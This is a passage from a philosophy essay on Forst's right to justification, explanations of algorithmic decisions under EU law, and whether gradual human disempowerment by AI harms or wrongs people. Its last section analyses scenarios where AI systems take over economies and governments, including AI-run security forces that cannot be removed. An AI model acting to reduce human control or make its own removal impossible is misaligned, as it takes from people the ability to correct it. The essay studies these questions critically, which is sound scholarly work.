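Bajaj and Rossi (2018), in *Noumenal Power, Reasons, and Justification*, examine a shorter argument for the right to justification, which starts from the nature of power. On their reading, Forst argues that power requires justification because power moves people by reasons, reasons move people only if they recognise them, and recognising a reason requires a justification. Bajaj and Rossi reject the last premise. Someone who fears a ruler's secret police can recognise that he has a reason to obey, even though nothing justifies the ruler's power.

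The argument depends on the sense of "justification". In the descriptive sense, fear of the police is a justification, so the disputed claim about recognition is true, but the conclusion is only that the ruler's subjects have some reason to obey him. In the normative sense, the conclusion would be important, but the claim is false. Bajaj and Rossi are therefore right that the nature of power doesn't give anyone a right to good reasons. Forst agreed with this much in his reply to Susen that same year, writing that "a descriptive theory cannot ground a normative one".

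The right therefore needs its own moral argument, and Bajaj and Rossi think Forst's argument breaks his own rules. They imagine that Maxine supports a tax because it respects everyone's right to justification. Shivani, a utilitarian who judges policies by how much they increase people's well-being, opposes it. If Maxine keeps arguing for the tax, she seems to be imposing her reasons on Shivani, which reciprocity forbids.

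Maxine could answer that whenever Shivani argues with her, Shivani relies on the right to justification, since arguing means exchanging reasons. But Forst criticised Habermas for a similar argument. Habermas had shown how people must justify moral claims if they take part in a certain kind of discussion, but not that they ought to justify them that way. Forst fills this gap with the moral insight that we owe other people reasons because they are ends in themselves. Bajaj and Rossi reply that someone can take part in moral discussion without having this insight.

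Forst's distinction between fundamental justice, which gives everyone equal standing in making decisions, and the further question of how to distribute goods offers Maxine a better answer. She can leave the tax to a vote in which she and Shivani have an equal say. This doesn't work when the dispute is about equal standing itself. If Maxine wants to limit political donations so that rich people don't have more influence than others, and Shivani thinks such limits do more harm than good, Maxine can't appeal to a procedure that they both already consider fair.

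Forst therefore has no proof that would convince someone who doesn't believe that people owe each other reasons. But he states this basic value openly and explains how to apply it, which Foucault's critics had asked Foucault to do. He can also answer Fraser's question about why anyone should resist domination, since on his account people who dominate others deny them reasons they are owed.

### Domination by a system

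A right to reasons is easiest to use against someone who could give them. Azmanova thinks Forst's theory works against relational and structural domination but misses systemic domination. In relational domination, some people have power over others because they have more money, knowledge or status. Structural domination comes from institutions such as private ownership of factories, which in Marx's account lets owners exploit workers even if wages rise. In systemic domination, everyone has to follow the logic of the system, including those who benefit most from it. Azmanova's example is the competitive pursuit of profit under capitalism.

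She adds that people can strengthen a system by winning a fair place in it. In her view, women who fought for equality with men in the labour market also made competition for profit seem more legitimate. If she is right, people may use their right to justification to challenge unequal treatment without ever questioning what they are competing for.

Forst replies by asking who dominates the capitalists. The system may constrain them, but he uses "domination" only for what some people, groups or classes do to others. If a system could dominate, one would have to say that capitalism dominates capitalists and racism dominates racists. He doubts that owners are as helpless as Azmanova suggests, and mentions Friedrich Engels, who helped run a textile firm and used the income to support Marx. He also thinks blaming a system excuses the people who profit from it.

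Forst gives structures a role in his account of power. He thinks economic institutions depend on beliefs about property, fairness and desert, and last partly because people come to believe there is no alternative. Structures also give some people "noumenal capital", the standing that leads others to obey a priest, an officer or an employer. But he doesn't think structures exercise power themselves. If women keep to a patriarch's rules after he has gone, Forst calls this influence rather than power, because nobody is using power over them on purpose. He therefore accepts much of what Foucault meant by a strategy without a strategist, but he doesn't call it an exercise of power.

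Hayward objected to this account with her example of American housing, where even white families who rejected racism had financial reasons to buy in white suburbs. Forst answers that these buyers had beliefs too, for instance that they couldn't change the system or that it served their families' interests. They did, but the beliefs that led them to buy weren't the racist ones that had created the suburbs. And a buyer who believed she couldn't change the housing market alone was correct, so criticizing her beliefs wouldn't have helped much.

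Forst's dispute with Azmanova is partly about words. She objects to particular constraints that nobody has justified, not to constraints as such, since every society has them. Forst says that his theory can also be used to question the basic logic of an unjustifiable economic system. Both theorists would therefore let people demand a justification for competition for profit, whether or not the theorists call it domination.

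Forst still differs from Azmanova in thinking that agents are always responsible for injustice. When a structure is unjust, he asks who benefits from it and who could change it but doesn't. These questions are useful for the competing firms that Kulveit and colleagues describe, whose investors may gain even if their managers have little choice. If nobody gained and nobody could change the rules, Azmanova's category would still apply, but Forst would have no one to accuse. People could still ask for reasons, but nobody could give them, which can also happen when software makes a decision that no official understands.

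## Whether people are owed justifications for algorithmic decisions

When a program turns someone down, she may want to know how it reached its result, why the result was right in her case, or why anyone should let it decide. Forst's right to justification seems well suited to such requests. His theory of power fits them less well, because it applies only where somebody accepts a reason, and software can stop people from doing things without giving them one.

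### A score, a sales pitch and a blocked payment

Suppose a lender's program scores each applicant, and a clerk refuses everyone with a low score. Forst's definition fits the score's effect on the clerk. The program's designers meant lenders to act on the score, and because the clerk thinks a low score is a good reason to refuse someone, she refuses people she would otherwise have accepted. The definition doesn't fit the score's effect on the applicant, because the clerk refuses him whatever he thinks of the score.

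Forst's account also explains why such scores sometimes fail to influence staff. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners see a risk score for each child reported as possibly mistreated, then decide whether to send an investigator. Zeynep Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites research by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, who found racial disparities in the tool's predictions. The screeners reduced these disparities in practice because they mistrusted the tool's recommendations.

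Suppose a shop's chatbot persuades a man that he needs a more expensive phone. This case fits Forst's account of power best, because the man acts on a reason he accepts. Forst also requires that somebody intended the response. The shop did if it set up the chatbot to sell expensive phones, even if no employee knew what it would tell this customer. If a program built only to answer questions happened to change his mind, Forst would probably call that influence, not power.

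Finally, suppose a bank's software blocks a woman's rent payment. She hasn't accepted a reason or decided anything, so Forst's definition of power doesn't cover her case, just as it doesn't cover Besch's drugged villagers. But if she then stops sending money to her brother for fear of another block, and the bank wanted that, the bank does have power over her in Forst's sense. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* covers all three cases by defining power more broadly, as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return.

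The woman still has Forst's right to justification, as the villagers do, so she can demand reasons from her bank without first proving that the block was an exercise of noumenal power.

### Explaining a result and justifying it

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a patient, Tom, whom a program has placed low in the queue for a kidney. An explanation of the output would describe how his medical data led to that position. A justification of the decision would give reasons why it is right for him to wait longer than others. A justification of the system would give reasons for ranking patients this way at all.

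LIME, one of several methods engineers have for explaining a program's outputs, finds a much simpler formula that gives the same answer for one person. If a lender's program refused an applicant, the lender might use the formula to attribute the refusal to his income. Babic and colleagues compare this method to drawing a straight line that touches a curve at one point. The line moves away from the curve elsewhere, so the formula that fits one applicant may not fit the next.

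Another method, SHAP, divides a result among the inputs as friends might split a taxi fare. In Babic and colleagues' example, a ride costs $10 if Alice takes it alone, $15 if Bob does and $20 if they share. Alice adds $10 if we count her first and $5 if second, so her share is the average, $7.50. Bob's is $12.50. SHAP treats Steve's income and debts like the passengers. It can estimate how much his income contributed to the refusal, but it can't determine whether his income should have counted.

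Babic and colleagues think LIME and SHAP, two methods for explaining a program's decisions, are meant to provide the wrong kind of reason and fail to provide even that. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. A man might give blood only because the blood service will test it for a disease he fears he has. His motive explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk. LIME and SHAP seem to offer a program's equivalent of a motive, but they supply only an approximation made afterwards, and they don't supply a normative reason either.

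Babic and colleagues argue for a right to a justification instead of an explanation. People trust paracetamol because of the trials and institutions behind it, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Understanding a system can also be a reason to distrust it, as it would be if a perfectly transparent organ queue penalised patients who drive red sports cars. Babic and colleagues think a justification is unnecessary for each prediction in high-speed financial trading, important for decisions about scarce medical care, and suitable on request for many decisions in between.

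They are right that Tom needs more than a list of inputs, but justifications depend on explanations more than they acknowledge. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first and turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. Whether this disparity discredits the policy depends on whether the white patients really are sicker or the hospital is missing illness in Black patients. Judging the policy therefore requires an explanation of what caused the disparity.

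Officials can also find a respectable reason for almost any ranking. Suppose a program ranks Tom low for surgery because of his postcode, and his doctor says, truthfully, that the patients above him are more likely to survive it. The doctor's reason would justify the result, but the program would keep ranking people from that postcode low, including those with excellent chances. Babic and colleagues compare justification to an appeal, where judges review the trial judge's stated reasons without asking what actually moved her. But they admit in a footnote that it would matter if she had been bribed, so a judge's actual motive is sometimes relevant even on appeal.

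### Who decided, and by what right

Lazar rejects what he calls "mere justification" because a good decision may come from someone who had no right to make it. He sets three standards for power: it must serve justified goals, follow proper procedures and belong to people with the authority to use it. A wise dictator meets only the standard about goals. Lazar thinks power normally has to meet all three, but he makes an exception for urgent moral need.

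Lazar then argues that power exercised in secret can't meet the standards for procedure and authority. In his example, a town uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up some rubbish but can't show that the town appointed her. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. Even if she has authority and merely can't prove it, you have little reason to obey her, and the town can't tell the constables from impostors.

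Lazar infers that people who use software to exercise power must be able to explain how they use it. They should be able to show which rules and data they relied on, whether they treated like cases alike, whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed the result, and who made the important choices. Robodebt would have failed this test because its averaging rule had no proper legal basis. Most of these questions are about procedure, so officials can answer them without following every calculation inside a model. That also answers the objection that people don't fully understand human decisions either.

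One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, as when patients choose a drug that works for unknown reasons. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because researchers can test a drug in trials, and doctors and patients usually want the same thing. A welfare office or a social media company often lacks both safeguards.

Forst gives the right to an explanation to the people subject to a rule, while Lazar thinks officials and companies owe explanations mainly to the political community that authorises their power. These are often the same people, but Pamuk describes a case where they aren't. In March 2025 the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other terrorist groups and revoke the visas of those it identified. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half, and it didn't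 show the students its evidence.

Lazar's account gives foreign students some protection even though they can't vote in American elections, because he includes people whose freedom a system limits, and because proper procedure lets a person see the evidence and respond to it. But a closed briefing for members of Congress could meet much of his main requirement while a student still had no idea which post led to the loss of her visa. Forst's principle better explains why officials owe her a justification.

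Lazar thinks a private company that governs on the public's behalf, such as a platform that enforces copyright law, should meet much the same standards as a public body. A company that merely does business with the public's permission must show that it has that permission, but may not have to meet all the procedural standards.

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) look for new relations of power when judging automated decisions. They argue that a lender's legal right to refuse a loan needs no further defence, but that an outside firm's new influence over the decision does. Their example is COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial, which gave its maker influence that had belonged to the state. They add that making such a score fairer doesn't justify the firm's influence, and neither does public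 acceptance, because people tend to stop questioning systems they use every day.

### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk thinks explanations can increase the power they are supposed to limit. One popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, describes what would have changed the result. For example, an immigration office might tell an applicant that she would have received a permit if her bank balance had been higher. This increases her power-to, since she now knows how to get the permit.

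But suppose a child protection office used the same method and told parents they could keep their child if they moved house and gave up alcohol. The parents would have to obey without knowing why these changes mattered or whether the program had left out easier ones. Pamuk concludes that the explanation gives the state more power over them. She acknowledges that a human social worker can make the same demands, but parents can at least argue with a social worker.

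Only experts can use published technical details. Allegheny County was unusually open about its tool, and researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was biased. Pamuk says the county never publicly defended its aims and compromises to the families most affected.

She lists five things that officials could justify:

1. why a decision was appropriate in one person's case
2. the rule or algorithm that produced it
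3. the goal that the designers chose for the system
4. how, and how well, they trained it to reach that goal
5. its effects on different groups and on society.

Counterfactuals and technical disclosure deal with the first two. Pamuk wants officials to focus on the other three, and calls the result a system-level justification. For the visa policy, officials would have to say how they defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used as examples, and how many innocent students they were willing to expel to catch one sympathiser.

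Her best evidence is the British government's grading of school-leavers in 2020, after the pandemic forced it to cancel A-level exams. An algorithm (though not a machine-learning one) calculated grades from each school's past results and the students' rankings within their school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. If one of them had been told that a higher ranking would have helped, the explanation would have been useless to him and would not have revealed this pattern.

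Officials instead explained that they had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep overall results close to those of earlier years. The public could then connect the unequal results to that choice. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts. Pamuk points out that the algorithm had broken no law, so a purely legal review would have found nothing to correct.

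The case supports Pamuk's proposal, but the students' own results also mattered. They were angry because they could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, whereas most people have no similar prediction to compare with their credit score. If a school had entered one student's ranking wrongly, he would have needed an explanation of his own grade and a way to correct it, which a defence of the national policy wouldn't have given him. Pamuk accepts that courts should still protect individual rights, so her proposal is best as an addition to individual appeals.

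Pamuk also wants citizens to decide through politics what counts as a good justification. She rejects the view in Reuben Binns's *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that officials must appeal to values nobody could reasonably reject, because it leaves citizens too little to decide. The same objection applies to Forst's tests of reciprocity and generality. But a majority might accept a fraud detector that wrongly accuses members of an unpopular minority. Forst can say that the justification for it is bad even if it wins every vote, because it leaves out the minority's objections. Pamuk could reply that tests protect nobody unless people can force officials to apply them. Both points are sound, and campaigners could use Forst's tests as arguments in the hearings and protests that Pamuk recommends.

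### Whether a machine can break a ruler's duties

All these proposals apply standards for human power to decisions that software makes. Volkov (2025) questions this in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*. His main example is an argument from John Danaher, who wrote *The Threat of Algocracy*, that "algocracy", or rule by algorithms, would be illegitimate because it is opaque.

Volkov replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the government's obligations or the public's rights. A minister who hides her reasons, for instance, may be violating a duty to answer to parliament. Algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov thinks the standards for human rulers apply less strongly to them. He concludes that critics of algocracy need a new argument, not that algocracy would be legitimate.

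The person who chooses a program has duties, even though the program itself has none. Stone and Mittelstadt define legitimacy as a relation between the people a system affects and those who design, deploy or use it. On that definition, a welfare office can't escape its duty to give reasons by buying software.

This reply works as long as somebody could change the system or switch it off. Volkov's argument is stronger when algorithms govern a state and nobody can now change them, perhaps because the people who set them up are long dead.

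### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK, based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The refusal was puzzling because, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, reports that an Austrian court ruled in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by not giving CK "meaningful information about the logic involved". Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* reports that Vienna's city council had to enforce an order to explain CK's credit score, but the company offered only limited explanations. In February 2022 a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union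 what the law required, and the court answered in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22.

The Court held that CK could require a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision. A company can explain its procedure without disclosing the algorithm. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which says how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or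 court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

The word "actually" rules out a respectable reason thought up afterwards. On this point, the Court requires more than Babic and colleagues do. An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), had closed a loophole that let a scoring agency say it only calculated a number and the phone company say it only followed the number. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the company "draws strongly" on it.

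CK's right is still only a right to an explanation, which could describe a bad rule. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet told her truthfully that it lowers the score of anyone who has moved house twice in three years. If she had moved only once, she could correct the record. But if she had moved twice, to nurse her mother and then to go home, she would understand why she was refused and still have no reason to think the refusal was fair.

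To pass Forst's test of reciprocity, the company would need a reason that doesn't simply put its interests above hers. It might show that people who move often leave more bills unpaid, and that the difference is large enough to matter for a contract of €10 a month. It wouldn't be enough to say that the rule is profitable. The company could keep its method secret and still pass the test, provided it would accept the same protection for other people's secrets and a court, rather than the company, judges its claim.

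Generality is harder to satisfy with a letter to one customer. The rule about moving house would affect tenants more than homeowners, and without it, customers who always pay might have to cover other people's unpaid bills. Everyone in these groups should be able to share the reasons for the rule, but they would learn nothing from CK's letter about how the rule affects them. They could learn this from a system-level justification if the company published how often it turns away people who would have paid, and who those people are. The disclosure the Court ordered therefore doesn't satisfy reciprocity or generality by itself, but it gives CK some of the facts she needs to demand a better justification.

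### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR ruling concerns decisions that software makes alone, or that depend heavily on its score. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers decisions by a clerk who uses a score but makes up her own mind. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on certain "high-risk" systems and that significantly affect people. If someone thinks such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the organisation to show that the decision was right.

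As of October 2026, it isn't clear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the parts of the Act that weren't already in force began to apply on 2 August 2026, unless the EU had postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. But the amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, doesn't postpone Article 86, so the right appears to have applied since August.

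However, the postponed parts include the section that classifies systems as high-risk, which applies to the systems covered by Article 86 only from 2 December 2027. A customer could argue that these systems can already be identified because an annex to the Act lists them by purpose. A lender could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification applies. Until a court or the legislature settles this, the customer would be safer relying on the GDPR if her case meets its conditions.

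The annex lists credit scoring, but Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* notes that it leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud. So even after December 2027, Article 86 won't help the woman with the blocked rent payment if her bank's software suspected fraud. The bank has a fair reason for some secrecy, since thieves could use a detailed explanation to avoid detection. For such cases, Lazar proposes explaining the system to the public's representatives, which the bank could do through a regulator. The woman would still need someone at the bank to review her case and release the money before her rent is late.

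## Whether human disempowerment by AI is a harm

A woman whose bank has blocked her rent payment knows that she has lost something. People who gradually lose their influence over an economy may not notice, and they may be richer than before. Anyone who says that the loss harms them needs an argument like this one:

1. People will lose influence over economies, cultures and states through processes that nobody directs.
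2. Losing influence in this way is bad for people or wrongs them.
3. So these processes will harm or wrong people.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Theories of power without a holder help support the descriptive premise by explaining how separate decisions can add up to a result that nobody chose. But that premise is a forecast about AI, so it also needs evidence about wages, firms and governments. The theories don't support the evaluative premise. Foucault's wish to keep domination to a minimum could support that premise, but someone can accept his account of power without sharing that wish.

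A harm leaves someone worse off in some respect, while a wrong violates what someone is owed. An earthquake harms people without wronging them. A landlord who secretly reads a tenant's letters wrongs her even if she is never worse off as a result. A process that nobody directs looks more like the earthquake, so it should be easier to show that it harms people than that it wrongs them.

### Worse off than otherwise

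On the counterfactual account of harm, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. Suppose we could score how well a woman's life goes, and she would score 80 if AI systems took over most of the economy but 60 without AI. On this account, AI would benefit her by 20 points, however little influence she had left.

The result depends on the comparison. Suppose that on a slower path, people would have kept control of AI and her score would have reached 90. Compared with that, losing control leaves her 10 points worse off, though still better off than she is today. Kulveit and colleagues need this kind of comparison when they call even a prosperous future a loss of human potential. But they would also have to show that the better future was available. The competition that takes control away from people may be what makes the economy grow so fast.

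The result also changes if influence is part of welfare. Her extra comfort might then add 30 points while her lost influence subtracts 10, leaving her better off overall but worse off in one respect. The loss is therefore a harm, though this doesn't show that she should have turned down the bargain.

Whether influence is part of welfare depends on what welfare is. If welfare is pleasure, influence isn't part of it. If welfare is getting what one wants, influence counts for people who want it. But people often stop wanting what they can't have, which philosophers call adaptive preference formation. Prunkl, in *Human Autonomy at Risk?*, names this among the challenges from AI that have received much less attention than online manipulation. On a third kind of theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Influence could be one of these things, but anyone who claims it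 is would have to explain why.

Even someone who thinks influence has no value in itself has a reason to keep it, because people use it to correct mistakes. Suppose that keeping control would give the woman a guaranteed welfare score of 70, while giving it up would give her 80 if things go well and 10 if they go badly. If the chance of things going badly is one in five, her average score from giving up control is 66, so she should keep it. If the chance is one in ten, the average is 73, so she should give it up. I think this is the best welfare argument against disempowerment, but it depends on odds that nobody knows.

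A further difficulty is that one person's influence is tiny, so it is hard to show that she would be worse off without it. The harm comes from everyone losing influence together. Another difficulty concerns later generations. Over several decades, a change this large affects who meets whom and therefore who is born. People born into a world run by AI wouldn't otherwise have existed, so they can't be worse off than they would have been. Philosophers have no agreed solution to this, which is called the non-identity problem.

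Researchers can avoid these comparisons by treating the loss of control itself as the harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) proposes a way to measure this loss. In its experiments, an AI assistant that helped one person could significantly reduce a bystander's control over the environment. The researchers substantially reduced this effect, but doing so left the person the assistant was helping significantly worse off, and they say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. Their measure can detect losses of control that a welfare score would miss. But locking a door also reduces a burglar's control over a house, so researchers need another standard to judge which losses are bad.

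### Five standards and five cases

The evaluative premise could rest on any of five standards:

- **Welfare:** it is bad for people to be worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- **Autonomy:** it is bad for people to lose the ability to direct their own lives, whatever they get in return.
- **Republican non-domination:** it wrongs people to put them under a power that someone could use against them at will.
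- **Minimal domination:** it is bad for people to be unable to resist or change the power relations they live in.
- **The right to justification:** it wrongs people to subject them to rules that nobody can justify to them and that they have no way to challenge.

The standards give different results for relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments, crime is low and public services work well. People still vote, but their politicians rely on AI systems to write the laws and explain them. Eventually, almost all economic activity might serve AI operations unrelated to human purposes. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich.

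In the third case, the cruel dictator whom Bales mentions loses control to AI systems that treat his subjects more gently but never consult them. In the fourth, a town lets AI run its buses and budget, votes every year on whether to continue, and keeps enough trained staff to take over. In the last, every adult in a country makes a well-informed decision to hand the government to AI permanently.

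The table shows whether the loss of influence is objectionable by each standard.

| Case | Welfare | Autonomy | Republican non-domination | Minimal domination | Right to justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative disempowerment | Only if people could have been better off, or if influence is part of welfare | Only if people lose control of their own lives | Yes, if an agent has the power | Yes, if the standard applies where nobody dominates | Yes, if people can't challenge the rules |
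| Absolute disempowerment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if an agent has the power | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Dictator loses control | For him, but probably not for his subjects | No | Not for him, but his subjects have a new master | Not for him, but perhaps for his subjects | Not for him, but his subjects still lack a say |
| Revocable delegation | No, if it works well | No | No | No | No |
| Irrevocable delegation by consent | No, if it works well | Contested | Yes | Yes, unless the alternative is worse | Contested, mainly because of later generations |

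### Comfort without influence

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, defends the autonomy standard in its strongest form. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do, including about what they eat, whom they date and which jobs they take. People can insist on deciding for themselves and do worse, or they can obey. Krook compares obedience to a conservatorship, in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone who can't manage them. He holds that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy.

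That claim is too strong as stated. A patient under anaesthetic for a heart operation gives up all control for a few hours, and a working heart amply compensates for this. Krook must mean a loss that is lasting and nearly complete, and his main example is slavery. Slave owners in the American South claimed that their slaves were happy, and most people now think this would not have excused slavery even if it were true. But Krook also argues that it was false. He quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes that people without freedom can't be truly happy. If so, slavery is bad for people's welfare, and the example can't show that losing autonomy is bad for people who really are happy.

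Relative disempowerment needn't involve the loss that Krook describes. Most people already choose their own job, partner and dinner while having no effect on what the economy produces. Prunkl distinguishes autonomy as authenticity from autonomy as agency, or roughly, having values of one's own from being able to act on them. In a prosperous future, people might keep both in private life and lose agency only in public affairs. Anyone who thinks this violates their autonomy must also hold, as many democrats do, that governing oneself includes governing together.

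Kulveit and colleagues judge cultural disempowerment less harshly than economic disempowerment. They compare humanity's possible future with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and connections with one another are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but who are marginal in the states where they live. They say a similar future for human culture as a whole is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they worry that people would be less able to stop harmful trends. This is again the welfare argument about correcting mistakes, so even for them, influence over culture may matter mainly as protection against such trends.

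Absolute disempowerment is easier to judge, because people who can't afford food or housing are badly off by almost any measure. One exception is a measure that counts only pleasure. Kulveit and colleagues point out that entertainment and pleasure-giving drugs might be cheap while necessities were not. People who were drugged and homeless could therefore score quite high on this measure, which I take as a reason to reject it.

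The republican entry in that row is surprising. If people go hungry because markets have come to serve AI systems, perhaps nobody has decided that they should. Kulveit and colleagues say that people might come to resemble cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence, but the comparison is inexact because a farmer decides how cattle are treated.

### Whether domination needs an agent

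The republican standard comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. He holds that someone dominates another person to the extent that they can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other person is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if it depends only on the interferer's will and need not take account of the interests or opinions of those affected. Having this power counts as domination even if it is never used, as with Schubert's kindly dictator.

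Pettit's definition of domination requires an agent, since a will has to belong to somebody. Hamilton (2025) explains in *Digital Domination* that Pettit also counts interference as unjust only if it is a "more or less intentional" attempt to worsen someone's choices. A passenger who happens to sit in another passenger's favourite seat hasn't wronged her. By the same reasoning, a manager who replaces her staff with AI may have power over those workers, but she doesn't intend to reduce humanity's influence and couldn't stop others from reducing it. No one's will controls the whole process of disempowerment, so it doesn't count as domination on Pettit's definition.

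Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton reports, think government by algorithm might reduce domination, because algorithms have no will and so can't dominate people. Algorithms also leave officials less discretion, and hunger or a bad mood doesn't affect their decisions. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions. Otherwise, the algorithm may simply carry out the will of the people who made it.

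That condition suggests one reply to the agent requirement, which is to look for the people behind the AI. Hamilton points to technology companies, whose algorithms influence what people buy and think, and whose users have little power to hold them to account. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that those who develop and deploy AI in fields such as healthcare dominate the people it affects. They make the important decisions, the systems are too opaque for others to hold them accountable, and social structures make it harder for others to object. In this account, structures matter because they strengthen one side, so there is still a dominating agent. It fits companies today quite well, but not the late stages of gradual disempowerment, when the executives have lost their influence too.

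Another reply is that the AI systems are the agents. This is reasonable if one system makes plans and could impose them on everybody. It is less convincing if millions of systems bid against one another and none controls the result, because they are then in the same position as the managers they replaced.

The most radical reply is to drop the requirement, as Azmanova does when she says that the competitive pursuit of profit dominates even those who gain from it. Critics then need another way to distinguish domination from natural misfortunes such as bad weather. Hayward's conditions for which constraints theorists of power should study are a good start, because they include that people made the constraint and could remedy it. But these conditions need amending for AI. If people lost their influence irreversibly, they could no longer remedy the loss, so it would stop meeting the conditions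 just when it became most serious. It would be better to ask whether people could have prevented the loss while it was happening.

Dropping the requirement that power have a holder also makes the republican remedy harder to apply. Republicans want the weaker party to have some control over the stronger one, through courts, elections or the right to leave. If there is no stronger party, people can only change the rules that everyone follows, and they need to act together to do so.

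A republican can often object to relative disempowerment without going this far, because the remedy is likely to give some agent power over people. Suppose that people can no longer earn a living and the state supports them from taxes on AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this only shifts the burden, because citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. They compare it to states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their people. Even a generous government has the power that Pettit describes if it can cut off everyone's income and has little to fear from them.

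If no such agent appears, I don't think republicans should stretch the word "domination" to cover the case. A drought doesn't dominate anybody, and people still have good reason to build reservoirs. Republicans would give up the claim that the process itself wrongs anyone, but they could still blame a legislature that saw it coming, could have stopped it and did nothing.

### When a dictator loses control

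The dictator's case shows that losing influence isn't always a wrong. He may be harmed, since he will probably enjoy life less without his palace, but he had no right to what he lost. The autonomy standard protects his control over his own life, not over other people's.

If a tyrant who ruled the world lost power to AI, that would disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense, although the tyrant's subjects had no influence to lose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concedes that its score for human influence doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. It also concedes that deciding whether a loss of agency is existential requires normative judgements about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A high score for humanity as a whole can therefore be good or terrible, depending on who has the influence.

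The subjects' position is harder to judge. The new regime treats them better, so their welfare has improved, but by the republican standard they have only changed masters, and their prospects may be worse than before. A dictator grows old, and he needs soldiers and police officers who might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues regard this need for human staff as a check on even totalitarian states. A government that runs its security forces with AI lacks this check, so the gentler regime could be much harder to remove than the dictator was. Whether the exchange is worth it depends on how cruel the dictator was and how likely his subjects were to overthrow him. I expect it would clearly be worth it for people in a torture chamber.

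### Handing over decisions

Delegation is acceptable by all five standards if it can really be revoked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. Meaningful agency doesn't require them to supervise every action.

However, a right to take decisions back can become worthless even if no one repeals it. Suppose the town in the example stops training bus planners because the AI has never needed help. After fifteen years the town still holds its annual vote, but voting to end the arrangement would leave it without buses. Krook expects people across society to lose skills in this way. Sharma and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from being disempowered, but here losing the skill leaves the town without a choice. A sensible test of revocability is whether people could take over tomorrow without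 unbearable hardship, and the town could find out by running its own buses for one week a year.

The most difficult case is when people permanently hand power to AI by consent. If everyone agrees to this, understands what it involves and benefits from it, a critic who calls it a harm seems to be telling people what they ought to want.

Defenders of autonomy can disagree about whether it is a harm if people choose to hand over their government to AI permanently. Respecting people's autonomy normally means respecting their decisions, including irreversible ones such as having a child. But parents go on making other decisions afterwards. John Stuart Mill thought the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all further use of it. Handing over the government permanently falls between these two cases, because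 people would give up every later decision about public affairs but might keep their private ones. Krook's comparison with a conservatorship is too mild for this case, since a court can end a conservatorship if the person recovers.

For republicans, consent makes no difference to whether the arrangement is domination, because that depends on the power that exists after the vote. A master whom people chose is still a master if they can't dismiss him. Someone who wants to minimise domination would usually agree, but could make an exception if the only alternative were a war that would leave most survivors under military rule, since the vote might then result in less domination overall.

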